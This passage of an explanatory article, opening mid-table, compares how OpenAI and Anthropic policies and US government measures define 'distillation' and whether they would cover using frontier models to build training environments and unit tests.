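| OpenAI, September: unauthorised, systematic use of "outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce, or improve another model" | Covered | Covered if read literally |
| Anthropic, February: "training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one" | Doubtful | Probably not covered |
| Anthropic, October: covert campaigns to "extract the capabilities of one model and replicate them in another" | Arguable | Probably not covered |
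| Fable 5 policy: "requests targeting frontier LLM development" | Covered if the purpose is clear | Covered |

The second row is uncertain because of the word "on", since unit tests only score the attempts that a model trains on. Anthropic evidently meant something wider, because the same announcement lists generating tasks for reinforcement learning among the campaigns' aims. But Anthropic's September report put Alibaba's work on environments under activity "beyond distillation".

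OpenAI's wording avoids this problem because a test is an output that helps to train a model. But a corrected line in a training script is also such an output, so the definition, read literally, covers any engineer at another AI company who systematically uses OpenAI's models to write training software without permission.

These distinctions may not matter much for the Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so those companies would be breaking its access rules whatever they asked Claude to write. The distinctions matter more for customers with legitimate accounts, such as vendors and rival developers in the United States. A provider can close their accounts, but to win a claim for breach of contract, it would probably have to show how they used the tests.

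### US government measures

In its first response, in April 2026, the White House promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to "hold foreign actors accountable for industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Uren points out that this commits the government only to exploring measures, not to taking any. The wording also fits environment-building poorly, because a project of a few hundred thousand calls is hardly industrial-scale, and the earlier question of whether such work counts as "distillation" applies here too.

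Restrictions on named companies or models don't depend on such definitions. In June, the government was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The government also briefly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren thinks these controls would probably have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the models, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using them. They would also have stopped companies from building environments with those models. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls.

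OpenAI was still asking Congress for legislation and tighter export controls in November, when it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, according to 新智元. Whether a new law covered environments would depend on its wording. Most environment-building would stay legal under a ban on training a model to reproduce another model's outputs, but a ban on using those outputs to improve a model in any way would prohibit it, along with much ordinary programming.
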